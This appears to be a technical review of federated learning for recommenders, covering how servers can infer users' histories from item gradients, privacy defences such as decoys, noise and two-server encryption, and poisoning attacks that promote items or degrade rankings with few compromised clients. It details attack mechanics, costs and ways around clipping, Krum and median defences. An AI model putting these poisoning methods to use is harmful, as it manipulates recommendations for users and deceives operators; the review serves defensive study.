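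Backdoors are also possible when at most 0.01% of clients are compromised. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit backdoor worked half the time with that share, though only against plain averaging, and clipping might well have prevented it. None of the four studies compared here tests a backdoor against clipping with 0.01% of clients compromised, although this is probably the most useful case for the operator of a large keyboard federation.

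### What platforms offer and what live systems reveal

Few operators get strong defences from their software by default. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. Only three list a robust aggregation rule: IBM's framework, Alibaba's FederatedScope and Flower, all of which offer Krum. Seven list secure aggregation and 12 list differential privacy. Shejwalkar and colleagues had earlier reported that all the federated applications they knew of used plain averaging.

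The survey covers toolkits and simulators, so it does not show which defenses any live service uses. A company can add its own limit on the length of client updates to a platform that lists no security features, or leave Krum unused on a platform that offers it. The 12 platforms with differential privacy presumably include clipping code, but the operator would still have to enforce clipping against hostile clients.

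The evidence on both sides comes from simulations. Shejwalkar and colleagues used public datasets because companies keep the data from real federations private. Mouri and colleagues describe how malware might attack Gboard, but label the scenario hypothetical. The real malware they cite includes Triada and Joker, which infected Android phones, and Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment. These cases show that attackers can compromise many devices or choose their targets precisely, but not that anyone has used such access to poison a federated model.

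A lack of public incidents would not show that the risk is low either. A model made two points worse by an attack looks like an ordinary model, a backdoor may affect only a few users, and secure aggregation prevents the server from keeping individual updates as evidence. Chen and colleagues advise operators to test attacks against their own mix of clients and selection rules, and to watch for unexplained swings in accuracy during training as well as a low final score.

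## What clients share in a federated recommender

The keyboards and image classifiers discussed so far have one shared model, and most clients train most of it. In a federated recommender, each client keeps one part of the model private and trains only a small part of the rest. This affects how much the server can learn from an update and how many honest updates an attacker has to outweigh.

### Recommendation by embeddings

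A recommender uses the past choices of many users to predict which films, songs or products each user will like. A common method, matrix factorisation, learns an embedding (a short list of numbers) for every user and every item. The dot product of a user embedding $u$ and an item embedding $v$ is that user's score for the item. If $u=(0.6,-0.8)$ and $v=(0.5,0)$, the score is $0.6\times0.5-0.8\times0=0.3$. The system recommends the highest-scoring items that the user has not yet tried.

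Some recommenders learn from ratings, but many have only implicit feedback, such as a record of what each user watched or bought. The label $y$ is then 1 for an item the user chose and 0 for any other. The logistic function $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns a score into a probability, so a score of 0.3 becomes 0.57. A model trained only on chosen items could predict 1 for everything, so each user also trains on negatives, which are randomly sampled items they have not chosen. Neural collaborative filtering replaces the dot product with a small neural network, which adds some shared weights but keeps the user and item embeddings.

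### Keeping the user embedding on the device

*Federated Collaborative Filtering for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommendation System* (Ammad-ud-din, Ivannikova and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design that most later systems follow. The server holds the item embeddings and sends them to every client. Each client computes the user embedding that best fits its own history, then computes a gradient for each item embedding and uploads these gradients. The server sums the gradients for each item and uses the total to update that item's embedding. The history and the user embedding stay on the device.

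On a set of film ratings from 6,040 people, the federated model's top ten recommendations had a precision of 0.299, compared with 0.301 for the same model trained centrally. Across five measures, the average difference was under 0.5%. The embeddings were small, though, with at most four numbers each.

In this design, clients send single gradients, as in FedSGD. Ammad-ud-din and colleagues thought that FedAvg might not suit matrix factorisation. Recent attack studies such as *Spattack* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) still use the gradient version. Other systems train for longer on the device. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a general algorithm in which clients return either trained parameters or gradients, and the server typically combines them with FedAvg.

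Papers do not always use the name FedAvg precisely. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems*, have each client make 20 passes over its data and upload the resulting item embeddings. They call the merging step FedAvg, but their formula adds up the embeddings without dividing by the number of clients. With 100 clients, that formula would multiply an embedding that no client had changed by 100, so their code presumably does something else.

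Whether the server sums or averages gradients matters most for unpopular items. If only one client in a cohort of 1,000 has a gradient for an item, a sum applies that gradient in full, while an average over the cohort applies a thousandth of it and would hardly change the item's embedding. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Federated Matrix Factorization* (2022) sums each item's gradients over the users who rated it. *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses a sum when the server has no defence. A sum gives every client a weight of 1, so a malicious client does not need to multiply its gradient by the cohort size, as it would in model replacement.

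### What an item's gradient contains

For implicit feedback, the usual loss on one user and one item is

$$\ell=-y\log\sigma(u\cdot v)-(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(u\cdot v)\big).$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to the score $u\cdot v$ is $\sigma(u\cdot v)-y$, and the derivative of the score with respect to $v$ is $u$. Multiplying the two gives the item's gradient:

$$\nabla_v\ell=\big(\sigma(u\cdot v)-y\big)\,u.$$

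If the user in the example chose the item, then $y=1$ and the multiplier is $0.574-1=-0.426$. The client uploads $-0.426\times(0.6,-0.8)$, or about $(-0.26,\,0.34)$. The server moves $v$ in the opposite direction, towards $u$, which raises the item's score for this user and for others with similar tastes. But the uploaded gradient is a multiple of the user embedding, which was supposed to stay private.

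The server can also see which items a client trained on. A client that used 125 items from a catalogue of 10,000 has non-zero gradients for those 125 and zeros for the rest. McMahan and colleagues had noted the same leak for words in sparse text models.

The gradient values also reveal the direction of $u$, at least up to its sign, because all the item gradients from a single step are multiples of $u$. The multiplier is always negative for chosen items and positive for sampled negatives. For example, if the user did not choose a second item with $v=(-0.5,\,0.5)$, its gradient is $0.33u$, or about $(0.20,\,-0.27)$, which points the opposite way from the first item's gradient. The server can therefore sort a client's gradients into two groups with opposite directions. A server operator who knows that clients sample four negatives for every chosen item can then identify the smaller group as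 the user's history.

Even if clients upload a gradient for every item, the server can still tell which items a user watched. Ammad-ud-din and colleagues use this method with a squared-error loss. For an item the user has not watched, the client uploads $-(u\cdot v)\,u$. If $c$ is the length of $u$ and $\hat u$ its direction, this equals $-c^2(\hat u\cdot v)\,\hat u$. The server knows $v$ and can recover $\hat u$ from the gradients, except for its sign, which cancels in this formula. It can therefore calculate $c^2$ from any unwatched item. The same value fits every other unwatched item but not the watched ones, whose gradients follow a different formula. One update can therefore expose a whole viewing history, although the paper concludes that the method works "while fully preserving the user's privacy".

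### Recovering choices and ratings

Ratings are slightly harder to recover than yes-or-no choices. With squared error, the gradient for an item with rating $r$ is proportional to $(r-u\cdot v)\,u$. One gradient does not determine the rating, because a longer user embedding with a smaller prediction error gives the same product. *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that two successive gradients are enough. The ratios between the entries of the first gradient are the same as those between the entries of $u$, so only the scale of $u$ is unknown. The server knows how the device updates $u$, so it can write the next user embedding in terms of that scale. The second gradient then gives an equation that the server can solve numerically for the scale, which lets it compute the ratings.

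Chai and colleagues give the algebra for the attack but do not test it on data. The attack requires updates from the same user in two successive rounds. Such updates are available if every client takes part in every round, but rare if the server draws small cohorts from millions of phones.

When clients train for many steps or use a neural network, their item updates are no longer exact multiples of one vector. Yuan and colleagues designed an attack for this case. In their attack, the server follows the protocol but tries to work out which of a client's training items are real choices and which are negatives. It has the uploaded item embeddings, the learning rate and the ratio of negatives to choices.

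The attack relies on an observed pattern. If two models start from the same item embeddings and train on mostly the same labels, an item's embeddings in the two models end up closer together when its label is the same in both. The server labels the client's items at random, in the right proportions, and trains its own model on them. It then compares the resulting embeddings with the client's and treats the closest 20% as correctly labelled. It keeps those labels, guesses the rest again and repeats the process.

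The table gives the attack's F1 score, which combines the share of its guesses that are right with the share of real choices it finds. Each client trained on four negatives for every real choice.

| Dataset | Average choices per user | Random guessing | Neural collaborative filtering | Graph-based recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (MovieLens) | 106 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Games (Steam) | 31 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
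| Phone products (Amazon) | 8 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

An average Steam user has about 31 real choices among 155 items. Picking 31 items at random would find about six of the real choices, while the attack on the neural model would find about 21. In the film data, users who had chosen fewer films were easier to expose.

The graph-based recommender resisted this attack better. Yuan and colleagues think this is because its private user embeddings capture more information, leaving less in the shared part. But *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2022) found graph-based recommenders significantly vulnerable to a different attack, in which a trained model infers users' personal attributes from their updates.

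*RAIFLE* describes a dishonest server that, besides studying the updates, alters the features of the items it shows to users, which makes their choices easier to reconstruct. The harm from any of these attacks depends on what the catalogue contains. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, point out that in a healthcare recommender, a single recovered interaction could expose a patient's treatment.

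### How few honest clients train an item

The sparsity that exposes users also makes unpopular items easier to manipulate. In the film and music datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, the most popular 15% of items received more than half of all interactions, and most others received very few.

Suppose 0.1% of users have chosen an item and the server draws a cohort of 1,000. On average, one honest client in the cohort has chosen the item, and in 37% of rounds none has. If every client also samples 100 negatives from 10,000 items, about ten of the others will train on the item as a negative. So about 11 honest clients train the item's embedding, and the other 989 have no effect on it.

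A compromised client can send a gradient for its chosen item every time the server picks it. If a share $\alpha$ of clients is compromised and an honest client trains on the item with probability $h$, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the malicious share of the item's gradients is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)h}.$$

In a model where every client trains every parameter, $h=1$ and the malicious share is $\alpha$. The table compares this case with two items from the example, a popular one chosen by 30% of users and an unpopular one chosen by 0.1%.

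| Compromised clients | Parameter that everyone trains | Popular item | Unpopular item | Unpopular item, no negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 8% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 48% | 91% |
| 5% | 5% | 15% | 83% | 98% |

An attacker who controls 1% of clients supplies nearly half of the gradients for the unpopular item. This share is the same whether the server sums or averages the gradients, because averaging divides honest and malicious gradients by the same cohort size.

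Counting clients also overstates how strongly the honest ones resist an attack. If the model gives the item a probability of 5%, each client that sampled it as a negative sends only 0.05 times its user embedding. If all user embeddings have about the same length, ten of these gradients add up to at most half that length. The single client that chose the item sends 0.95 times its embedding, and a malicious client can send a gradient of any length unless the server limits it.

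Real systems may sample fewer negatives than this example. Zhang and colleagues report that recommendations get worse with more than about four negatives per choice, and they use only one in their experiments. A user with 25 choices would then sample 25 negatives, and the number of clients training on the item as a negative would fall from ten to two or three. A larger catalogue also reduces the share of clients that sample a given item. With about 93,000 items and 100 negatives per client, only about one client in 1,000 would sample it. Very few honest clients would therefore train on an obscure product that an attacker wants to promote.

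### Decoys and noise

The simplest way to hide a user's choices is to upload decoys, which are updates for items the user has not chosen. Negatives used in training can also serve as decoys. According to Mi and colleagues, too few decoys expose the user's preferences, while too many make recommendations worse and overload the network.

Suppose a client with 25 choices adds 100 decoys from a catalogue of 10,000 items. With 64 numbers per embedding and four bytes per number, it uploads 32 KB instead of the 2.6 MB needed for the whole catalogue. But each uploaded item has a 20% chance of being a real choice, compared with 0.25% for a random catalogue item. If the client draws new decoys every round, only about one of the 100 will appear in both of any two rounds, so a server that can link the two uploads can discard nearly all the decoys. Keeping the same decoys prevents this, but the model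 then trains on less varied negatives. Decoys also fail when the values of the updates distinguish them from real choices, as they do with single gradients.

Clients can instead add random noise to their item embeddings before uploading them. They must also add noise to the embeddings of items they did not train on, because leaving those unchanged would reveal which items they used. The upload is therefore no longer small. Yuan and colleagues tested this on the film data. In the table, "hits" is the share of held-out choices that appeared in the top ten recommendations.

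| Noise (standard deviation) | Attack's F1, neural | Hits, neural | Attack's F1, graph-based | Hits, graph-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

When the noise was strong enough to bring the attack close to guessing, the neural recommender lost more than half its hits and the graph-based one lost about a quarter. Yuan and colleagues call this method local differential privacy, but their formula adds noise without first clipping the updates, so it gives no formal guarantee.

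They propose another defence, a penalty that discourages each client from changing the shared item embeddings, so that more of the learning happens in its private user embedding. On the film data, this reduced the attack on the neural model to the level of guessing without lowering hits. Other results were more mixed, although the paper says the defence achieves this in all cases. For the neural model on Amazon data, the attack's score never fell below 0.31. For the graph-based model on Steam, reducing the score to 0.22 lowered hits from 0.69 to 0.55. If the server's operator knew about the penalty, they could also include it when training their own models, which might make the attack stronger again.

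### Encrypting a sparse update

Cryptography can hide updates without making the recommendations worse, but hiding which items a client trained on takes much longer. Chai and colleagues used homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add up gradients without decrypting them. With 610 users and 2,560 films, one iteration took 335 seconds if users uploaded encrypted gradients only for films they had rated. The server could still see which films those were. Uploading gradients for every film hid this, but took 5,786 seconds. As a compromise, they suggest that users also upload gradients for some films they have not rated. However, all users in their system share one secret key, so if a single client passed it to the server, the server could decrypt every user's gradients.

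*Federated Neural Collaborative Filtering* (Perifanis and Efraimidis, 2021) combines neural collaborative filtering with a form of secure aggregation. In ordinary secure aggregation, clients also mask the zeros in their updates, so they have to upload values for the whole catalogue. For a catalogue of 9.3 million products with 64 numbers each, every client would upload about 2.4 GB per round.

Mai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *SecEmb*, reduce the upload by using two servers. The basic idea is to split an update into two lists that look random on their own. Suppose there are four items and the client's only change is +5 to the third. With arithmetic that wraps around at 100, it could send these lists:

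| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First server | 71 | 8 | 40 | 93 |
| Second server | 29 | 92 | 65 | 7 |
| Sum, wrapped at 100 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Neither server can tell which item changed. Each adds up the lists from all its clients, and combining the two totals gives the sum of the updates. Sending complete lists would still take a lot of bandwidth, so in SecEmb the client sends each server a short key for every item it trained on, and the server expands the key into a full list on its own. Clients also use these keys to download only the embeddings they need without revealing which ones. To hide how many items a user has chosen, every client pads or cuts its list of items to the same length.

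On a Yelp dataset with 93,386 items, this reduced each client's upload per round for matrix factorisation from 47.8 MB, with two-server aggregation of the full catalogue, to 0.52 MB. Accuracy did not change, whereas four methods that compress updates by approximating them made predictions 1.3% to 2.0% worse on average. The reduction is much smaller when item embeddings are only a small part of the model; for a deep network trained on 1,682 films, the upload fell only from 14.95 MB to 14.22 MB.

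In exchange, the servers do more work, because they must expand every key over the whole catalogue. With 1,000 clients, 125 items per client and a catalogue of 10,000 items, each server performs 1.25 billion evaluations per round. The two servers must also not share what they receive, and Lycklama and colleagues reported that organisations have struggled to arrange this.

Even when each update is perfectly hidden, the total can reveal it if an item has few contributors. If only one client in the cohort trained on an item, the item's total is that client's gradient. When clients send single gradients, this total is a multiple of the client's private user embedding. The server does not learn whose it is, but if another rare item's total lies along the same line, both probably came from the same person. Negatives make such cases less common by adding other clients' gradients to the total. Mai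 and colleagues also describe a version in which each of the two servers adds random noise to its total before they combine the totals, which makes the result differentially private.

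## How a few clients promote an item

Few honest clients train an obscure item's embedding, so an attacker with a small share of the clients can strongly influence the embedding's final value. The most likely attacker is a seller who wants a product recommended to more people.

### Fake ratings and false gradients

Sellers can attack a centralised recommender by opening accounts and entering fake ratings. In a random attack, the seller uses each fake account to rate the item they want to promote (the target) and other items picked at random. In a popular attack, the other items are best-sellers, so the model learns that people with mainstream tastes also like the target. More refined attacks calculate which fake ratings would promote the target most, but they need other users' histories, which a federated recommender keeps on the users' devices.

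Fake ratings can poison a federated recommender too, but an attacker who controls the client software can directly upload any gradient for the target item.

*FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on three datasets, with 5% of the clients malicious. The popular attack put the target in the top ten for 0.1% of users on MovieLens-100K (943 film viewers), 5% on MovieLens-1M (6,040 viewers) and 76% on Steam (3,753 game players). Random fake ratings never reached 0.5%. Fake ratings can therefore be effective, but the seller has to know which items are popular. The paper's own direct attack reached at least 94% on all three datasets.

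### What the attacker tries to raise

These percentages are exposure ratios. For a list of $K$ recommendations,

$$\mathrm{ER@}K=\frac{\text{users whose top } K \text{ contains the target}}{\text{users who have not already chosen it}} .$$

This measure can jump suddenly. If the target ranks eleventh for every user, ER@10 is zero, and a tiny increase in its score can take the ratio to 100%. The ratio also has no useful gradient, so attackers raise the target's predicted score instead. For a recommender that multiplies embeddings, the ideal gradient for the target's embedding $v$ is the one that every user would send after choosing the item, averaged over all $n$ users:

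$$\nabla_v=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-\sigma(u_i\cdot v)\big)\,u_i .$$

The server subtracts this gradient, which moves $v$ towards a weighted average of the user embeddings $u_i$. The attacker cannot see those embeddings and needs a substitute.

Clients can use a popular item's embedding to promote a target item, because training has pulled it towards the embeddings of the many users who chose the popular item. Suppose three users have embeddings $(1,0)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$, the target's embedding is $(-0.2,0.1)$ and a popular item's is $(0.9,0.1)$. The table shows the target's scores.

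| Change to the target's embedding | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Add the users' true average | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Add the popular item's embedding | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.26 |

Adding the popular item's embedding works about as well as adding the real average, and every client receives the item embeddings from the server.

### Copying popular items

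*PipAttack* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used this idea in the first attack designed for federated recommenders. The attacker sorts items into three levels of popularity and trains a small classifier to recognise an item's level from its embedding. The compromised clients then upload gradients that move the target item's embedding until the classifier puts it in the top level. They also raise the target's score for their own accounts and keep their gradients close to those they would have sent honestly.

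The attacker needs to know the items' popularity levels, and the researchers suggest getting them from music charts and published sales figures. In their experiments, however, they took the levels from the full dataset, which a real attacker would not have. Public charts may be good enough, since the attack needs only rough levels. With 10% of clients malicious on film data and 5% on phone products, the least popular item eventually reached every user.

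Zhang and colleagues (a different team from PipAttack's), who also gave the formula for an item's malicious share, designed PIECK, an attack that does not need popularity data. More clients train a popular item in each round and its embedding takes longer to settle, so the embedding moves further between rounds. To find popular items, a compromised client saves the embeddings it receives the first three times it takes part and adds up how far each one has moved. Some obscure items also move a lot early in training, but by round 20 few of them are still among the 50 that move most.

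The attacker can use the resulting list of popular items in two ways. One version of PIECK turns the target's embedding towards those of the popular items. Its effect fades late in training, when the model has learned individual tastes and no longer recommends the same items to everyone. The other version treats the popular items' embeddings as if they were users' embeddings and raises the target's score for these stand-in users. On MovieLens-100K, 98% of users had watched at least one of the ten items on the list. Longer lists eventually include unpopular items, which weakens both versions.

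### Estimating the users

FedRecAttack relies on interactions that people make public, such as likes, follows and comments. The attacker uses the current item embeddings to fit an embedding for each user to that user's public interactions, much as the user's own device does with the full history. The compromised clients then send gradients that raise the target item's score until it just passes the last item in each user's estimated recommendation list. Stopping there limits the damage to other recommendations. To resemble normal clients, each compromised client sends gradients for at most 60 items and caps the length of each gradient.

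In the main experiments the attacker saw 1% of all interactions, or about one film per user on MovieLens-100K. On that dataset, ER@10 was 0.1% with 1% of clients malicious, 0.8% with 2%, 74% with 3% and 95% with 5%. ER@10 counts only the top of the list, so a jump like the one between 2% and 3% would be expected. The attack had no effect without public interactions. The test favored the attacker because the visible 1% was a random sample of each user's history, while real likes and comments come from the people who choose to post them.

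*Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios* (Rong, He and Chen, 2022) presents attacks that need no such information. The first, A-ra, draws the embeddings of ten imaginary users at random from a normal distribution centred on zero and raises the target's score for them. It was designed for neural recommenders, in which clients also train a shared network that computes the scores. The network can learn to score the target highly for almost any user. If scores were simple dot products, the attack should achieve almost nothing, because a change to the target's embedding that raises its score for one user lowers it for a user with the opposite embedding, and the effects across random users largely cancel out.

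The second attack, A-hum, starts from the same random users as A-ra and adjusts them until the model predicts that they dislike the target. It then raises the target's score for these users. They stand in for honest clients that sampled the target as a negative and whose gradients therefore work against the attack. On MovieLens-1M with 0.1% of clients malicious, A-hum ended training with an ER@5 of 57%, compared with 23% for A-ra.

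### The attacks compared

The table gives results for MovieLens-1M in per cent. The hit ratio is the share of users whose held-out item appears in their top ten. PipAttack's figures come from Rong and colleagues, and those for the other attacks come from the papers that introduced them. The last column comes from Yan and colleagues, who retested most of the attacks with 0.1% of clients malicious. This column gives ER@5 for users outside a small target group, which is nearly all users.

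| Attack | Malicious clients | Exposure before and after | Hit ratio before and after | ER@5 in the 0.1% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PipAttack | 10% | 0 → 95.1 (top 5) | 59.4 → 43.8 | 100 |
| FedRecAttack | 10% | 0 → 96.9 (top 5) | 59.4 → 59.0 | 0 |
| A-ra | 0.1% | not given → 59.0 (top 10) | not given | not tested |
| A-hum | 0.1% | not given → 100 (top 10) | not given | 100 |
| PIECK, copying popular items | 5% | 0 → 90.5 (top 10) | 61.3 → 61.2 | 0 |
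| PIECK, popular items as users | 5% | 0 → 98.0 (top 10) | 61.3 → 61.0 | 58.4 |
| Spattack, target group only | 0.1% | not given → 100 (top 5) | 7.83 → 7.85 | 3.8 |

Hit ratios are comparable only within a row, since Yan and colleagues' were far lower than the others even without an attack.

PipAttack seems to reduce hits by a quarter, which would make it easy to notice, but the PipAttack paper reports competitive accuracy, and part of the drop may come from comparing different recommenders. Rong and colleagues tested PipAttack with its original settings, which included a neural recommender, but tested their own attack with matrix factorisation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests without an attack, the hit ratio on this dataset was 47.7% for a neural recommender and 61.3% for matrix factorisation. Four rival attacks in Rong and colleagues' table also had hit ratios of about 44%, whether 10% or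 40% of clients were malicious and whether or not the attack worked. Something the four tests had in common is therefore a more likely cause than the poisoning.

Zhang and colleagues later tested the 2022 attacks without the prior knowledge that FedRecAttack and PipAttack rely on, and FedRecAttack stopped working. With matrix factorisation, PipAttack reached 17% to 45% of users when 5% of clients were malicious, A-hum reached 13% to 31%, and A-ra reached almost nobody. With a neural recommender, PipAttack, A-ra, A-hum and both versions of PIECK all reached 100%, so the shared network is evidently easier to poison.

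In Yan and colleagues' test, A-hum and PipAttack still reached everyone on MovieLens-1M with 0.1% of clients, about six people, though both lowered the hit ratio from 7.8% to 7.2%. On Steam, with 0.2%, PipAttack had no effect and A-hum cut the hit ratio by a fifth. Mi and colleagues' survey lists several newer attacks, including PoisonFRS, which estimates an item's popularity from its distance to the average item embedding. In Yan and colleagues' test, PoisonFRS reached almost nobody outside the target group.

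Researchers disagree about whether sparse data helps the attacker. Rong and colleagues and PipAttack found sparser datasets easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues found their densest dataset the easiest, and attributed their weaker results on Amazon music to its larger catalogue. These findings could both be right, because sparse data leaves fewer honest clients per item to counteract the attack, but may also mean that no small set of popular items represents most users.

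### Promoting an item to one group

Yan and colleagues designed Spattack for an attacker who wants to reach only certain people. A seller of health supplements, for example, might want to reach older customers. The attacker picks items characteristic of the group, perhaps medicines and walking canes, and targets everyone who has chosen all of them, without ever learning who these people are.

Each compromised client creates two sets of fake user embeddings. It fits one set to users who chose the marker items but not the target, and the other to users who chose random other items. It then changes the target's embedding and the shared network so that the target's score rises for the first set and falls for the second.

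This basic version had no effect on either group on MovieLens-1M or Steam, because real users' choices overlap and the two aims conflict. The full attack pushes the two made-up sets apart and adds items similar to the markers. It also pulls the target's embedding towards those items, and rebalances the two aims during training according to how high the target ranks for each set. The results, in per cent, were:

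| Dataset | Malicious clients | Target group, ER@5 | Other users, ER@5 | Other users, ER@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.2% | 100 | 6.3 | 38.4 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.1% | 100 | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Steam | 0.2% | 100 | 6.3 | 57.7 |

An operator who tracks average exposure could easily miss this. If the target group is 0.5% of all users and the attack reaches all of them and nobody else, average exposure rises by half a percentage point. On MovieLens-1M, A-hum also reached the whole target group, but only by showing the item to every user. Spattack would have raised the average to about 5%. The hit ratio hardly changed either.

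The attack is much less precise than it appears from these percentages. The target group on MovieLens-100K had only seven members. The other 936 users had an ER@5 of 6.3%, so about 59 of them saw the item in their top five. This is hard to see from Yan and colleagues' combined score because it gives the two groups equal weight, and even an attack that does nothing scores 50%.

Yan and colleagues defined the target groups by marker items rather than demographics. For each film dataset, they picked ten fairly common films at random and targeted the people who had watched all ten, many of whom were probably just heavy viewers. Using five markers instead of ten enlarged the group to 30 people and increased spillover, raising ER@5 outside the group to 10%. Whether a seller could pick out older people through the medicines they buy is still untested.

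### Scrambling the rankings

An attacker may also want to make all the recommendations worse. *FedAttack* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tests a way to do this by changing only the training data. A compromised client labels the items closest to its user embedding as disliked and the most distant ones as chosen, then trains on those labels with the normal software.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings*, considered that approach too limited because it leaves the training program alone. Their ClusterAttack sorts the item embeddings into clusters and uploads gradients that pull each item towards the centre of its cluster. If $c(j)$ is the centre nearest to item $j$, the attack reduces

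$$\sum_j\lVert v_j-c(j)\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose a user's scores are 0.9 and 0.1 for the two items in one cluster, and 0.7 and 0.5 for the two in another. If scores are dot products, moving each pair to its centre gives both items in the first cluster a score of 0.5 and both in the second 0.6. The user's favourite item now ranks below both items in the second cluster and has the same score as an item the user dislikes.

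Fewer clusters do more damage but require larger changes. The attackers cannot see how bad the recommendations have become, so they check whether the items are forming clusters as planned. They increase the number of clusters if the items are not and reduce it if they are. They also clip each item's gradient to a normal-looking length, which they estimate from the honest gradients their own clients would have sent.

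Yu and colleagues argue that earlier untargeted attacks on federated learning often require attackers to control about 20% of clients, which is unrealistic for a service with millions of users. They suggest 1% as a reasonable assumption. They report that their attack, ClusterAttack, made recommendations noticeably worse on two public datasets and evaded many defences. ClusterAttack sends gradients for the entire catalogue, which would stand out in a system where clients upload gradients only for the items they trained on, but not in one where every client uploads gradients for the full catalogue for privacy.

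### Sampling and cost

Most of these experiments give the attacker far more opportunities than a large service would. In a federation of phones, a client will probably take part at most once. In the PipAttack film test, the server drew 10% of about 6,000 users per round, and 10% of users were malicious, so each round included about 60 of the attacker's clients. Rong, He and Chen had every malicious client upload in each of 30 passes, so six clients sent 180 poisoned updates.

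PIECK depends even more on repeated participation, because each client has to take part three times before it can attack. If a server draws 1,000 of a million phones per round, a given phone needs about 3,000 rounds to be drawn three times. Compromised phones could shorten the wait by sharing the embeddings they receive. An attacker with 100 phones would see a new version of the model about every ten rounds.

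The shares of malicious clients are also high. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% realistic for attackers who control the software. The tests of PIECK used 5%, which is 500 times that share, and even 0.1% is ten times as high. The datasets are too small for lower shares. Yan and colleagues used 0.2% on MovieLens-100K because 0.1% of its 943 users is less than one person.

None of the papers gives a price per client. At \$25 per phone, the figure used in the botnet argument, 1,000 clients would cost \$25,000 and make up 0.1% of a service with a million users. A seller might well pay that to promote an expensive product.

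An attacker who controls very few clients might still succeed if the item is obscure enough. With 0.01% of clients, the attacker would send half of the item's gradients if only one honest client in 10,000 trained on it. None of these studies tested an attacker with so few clients.

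## Which defences remain practical in federated recommendation

A seller who wants to promote one product needs to change only that item's embedding, which is a single row in the server's table. General defences limit or compare whole updates, and most honest clients in a cohort have never trained on that row. Applying these defences to each item separately fits the problem better, but requires information that a private recommender is meant to hide.

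### Clipping whole updates

Suppose an honest client trains on 125 items and changes each embedding by a length of 1. Its whole update has length $\sqrt{125}\approx11.2$, so the server needs a clipping bound at least that large to leave it unchanged. Under that bound, a compromised client can change only the target item's embedding and move it about as far as 11 honest clients could together.

The bound is also hard to choose because some users are much more active than others. *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that genuine users in a set of Yelp reviews updated between 28 and 2,046 items, with an average of 76. If each row has length 1, the bound must be about 45 to leave the most active user's changes at full size. A bound of about 8.7 would suit the average user but shrink the most active user's changes to a fifth of their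 size.

In *Manipulating Federated Recommender Systems*, Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a clipping bound of 1 against PSMU, an attack that promotes a target item using imaginary users with random purchase histories. With 0.1% of clients malicious, clipping kept the target out of most top-five lists in a neural recommender, but not in a graph-based one. With 1% malicious, the target reached every user of both recommenders.

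The server could instead clip each row separately, so that a compromised client can move an item no further than an honest client could. This helps less with obscure items. In the earlier example, the ten honest clients that had sampled the item as a negative together pushed it down by at most 0.5, so one attacker pushing it up by 1 still outweighs them.

### Why Krum favours clients that do very little

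Krum selects the update closest to the others, but even honest clients' updates are far apart if they trained on different items. If every changed row has length 1 and two clients have no items in common, the squared distance between their updates is the total number of items they trained on. This distance is 250 for two clients with 125 items each, but 145 if one of them has only 20, so Krum is biased towards less active clients.

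A compromised client can exploit this by sending an update that changes only the target item. The squared distance between this update and that of a client with 125 items is 126, less than for any honest client with more than one item. If Krum selects the compromised update, only the target item changes in that round.

Yu and colleagues found that Krum and the trimmed mean made film recommendations much worse even without an attack, while Multi-Krum and clipping did little harm. They think Krum and the trimmed mean discarded honest users whose tastes differed from the majority's.

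### Medians for one item at a time

When a median is calculated across the whole cohort, most of the values are zero. In the earlier example, 11 of 1,000 honest clients trained on an obscure item, so the other 989 values are zero and the item is never updated. A trimmed mean that drops 50 values at each end also removes all 11 contributions. Popular items are affected too. If 310 clients train on an item, the median is still zero because the other 690 values are zero.

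The server can avoid this by counting only clients that trained on the item. Suppose the one client that chose the item raises one entry of the item's embedding by 0.95, and the ten that sampled it as a negative each lower that entry by 0.05. Compromised clients then join the cohort and each add 1 to that entry.

| Compromised clients | Sum | Median with zeros | Median without zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
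| 0 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 5 | +5.45 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 12 | +12.45 | 0 | +1 |

When only one user has chosen an item, a median that excludes zero updates ignores that user's update, so the item falls in the rankings even without an attack. If attackers outnumber the honest contributors, they determine the median.

In *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that such items are common. In their data from the games shop Steam, 97% of games have fewer than 200 interactions. An attacker who controls 5% of the clients has 197, each of which can send an update for every game. Their attack, Spattack, is different from the subgroup attack of the same name. It is designed to ruin all recommendations, and its strongest version assumes that the attacker knows every honest gradient.

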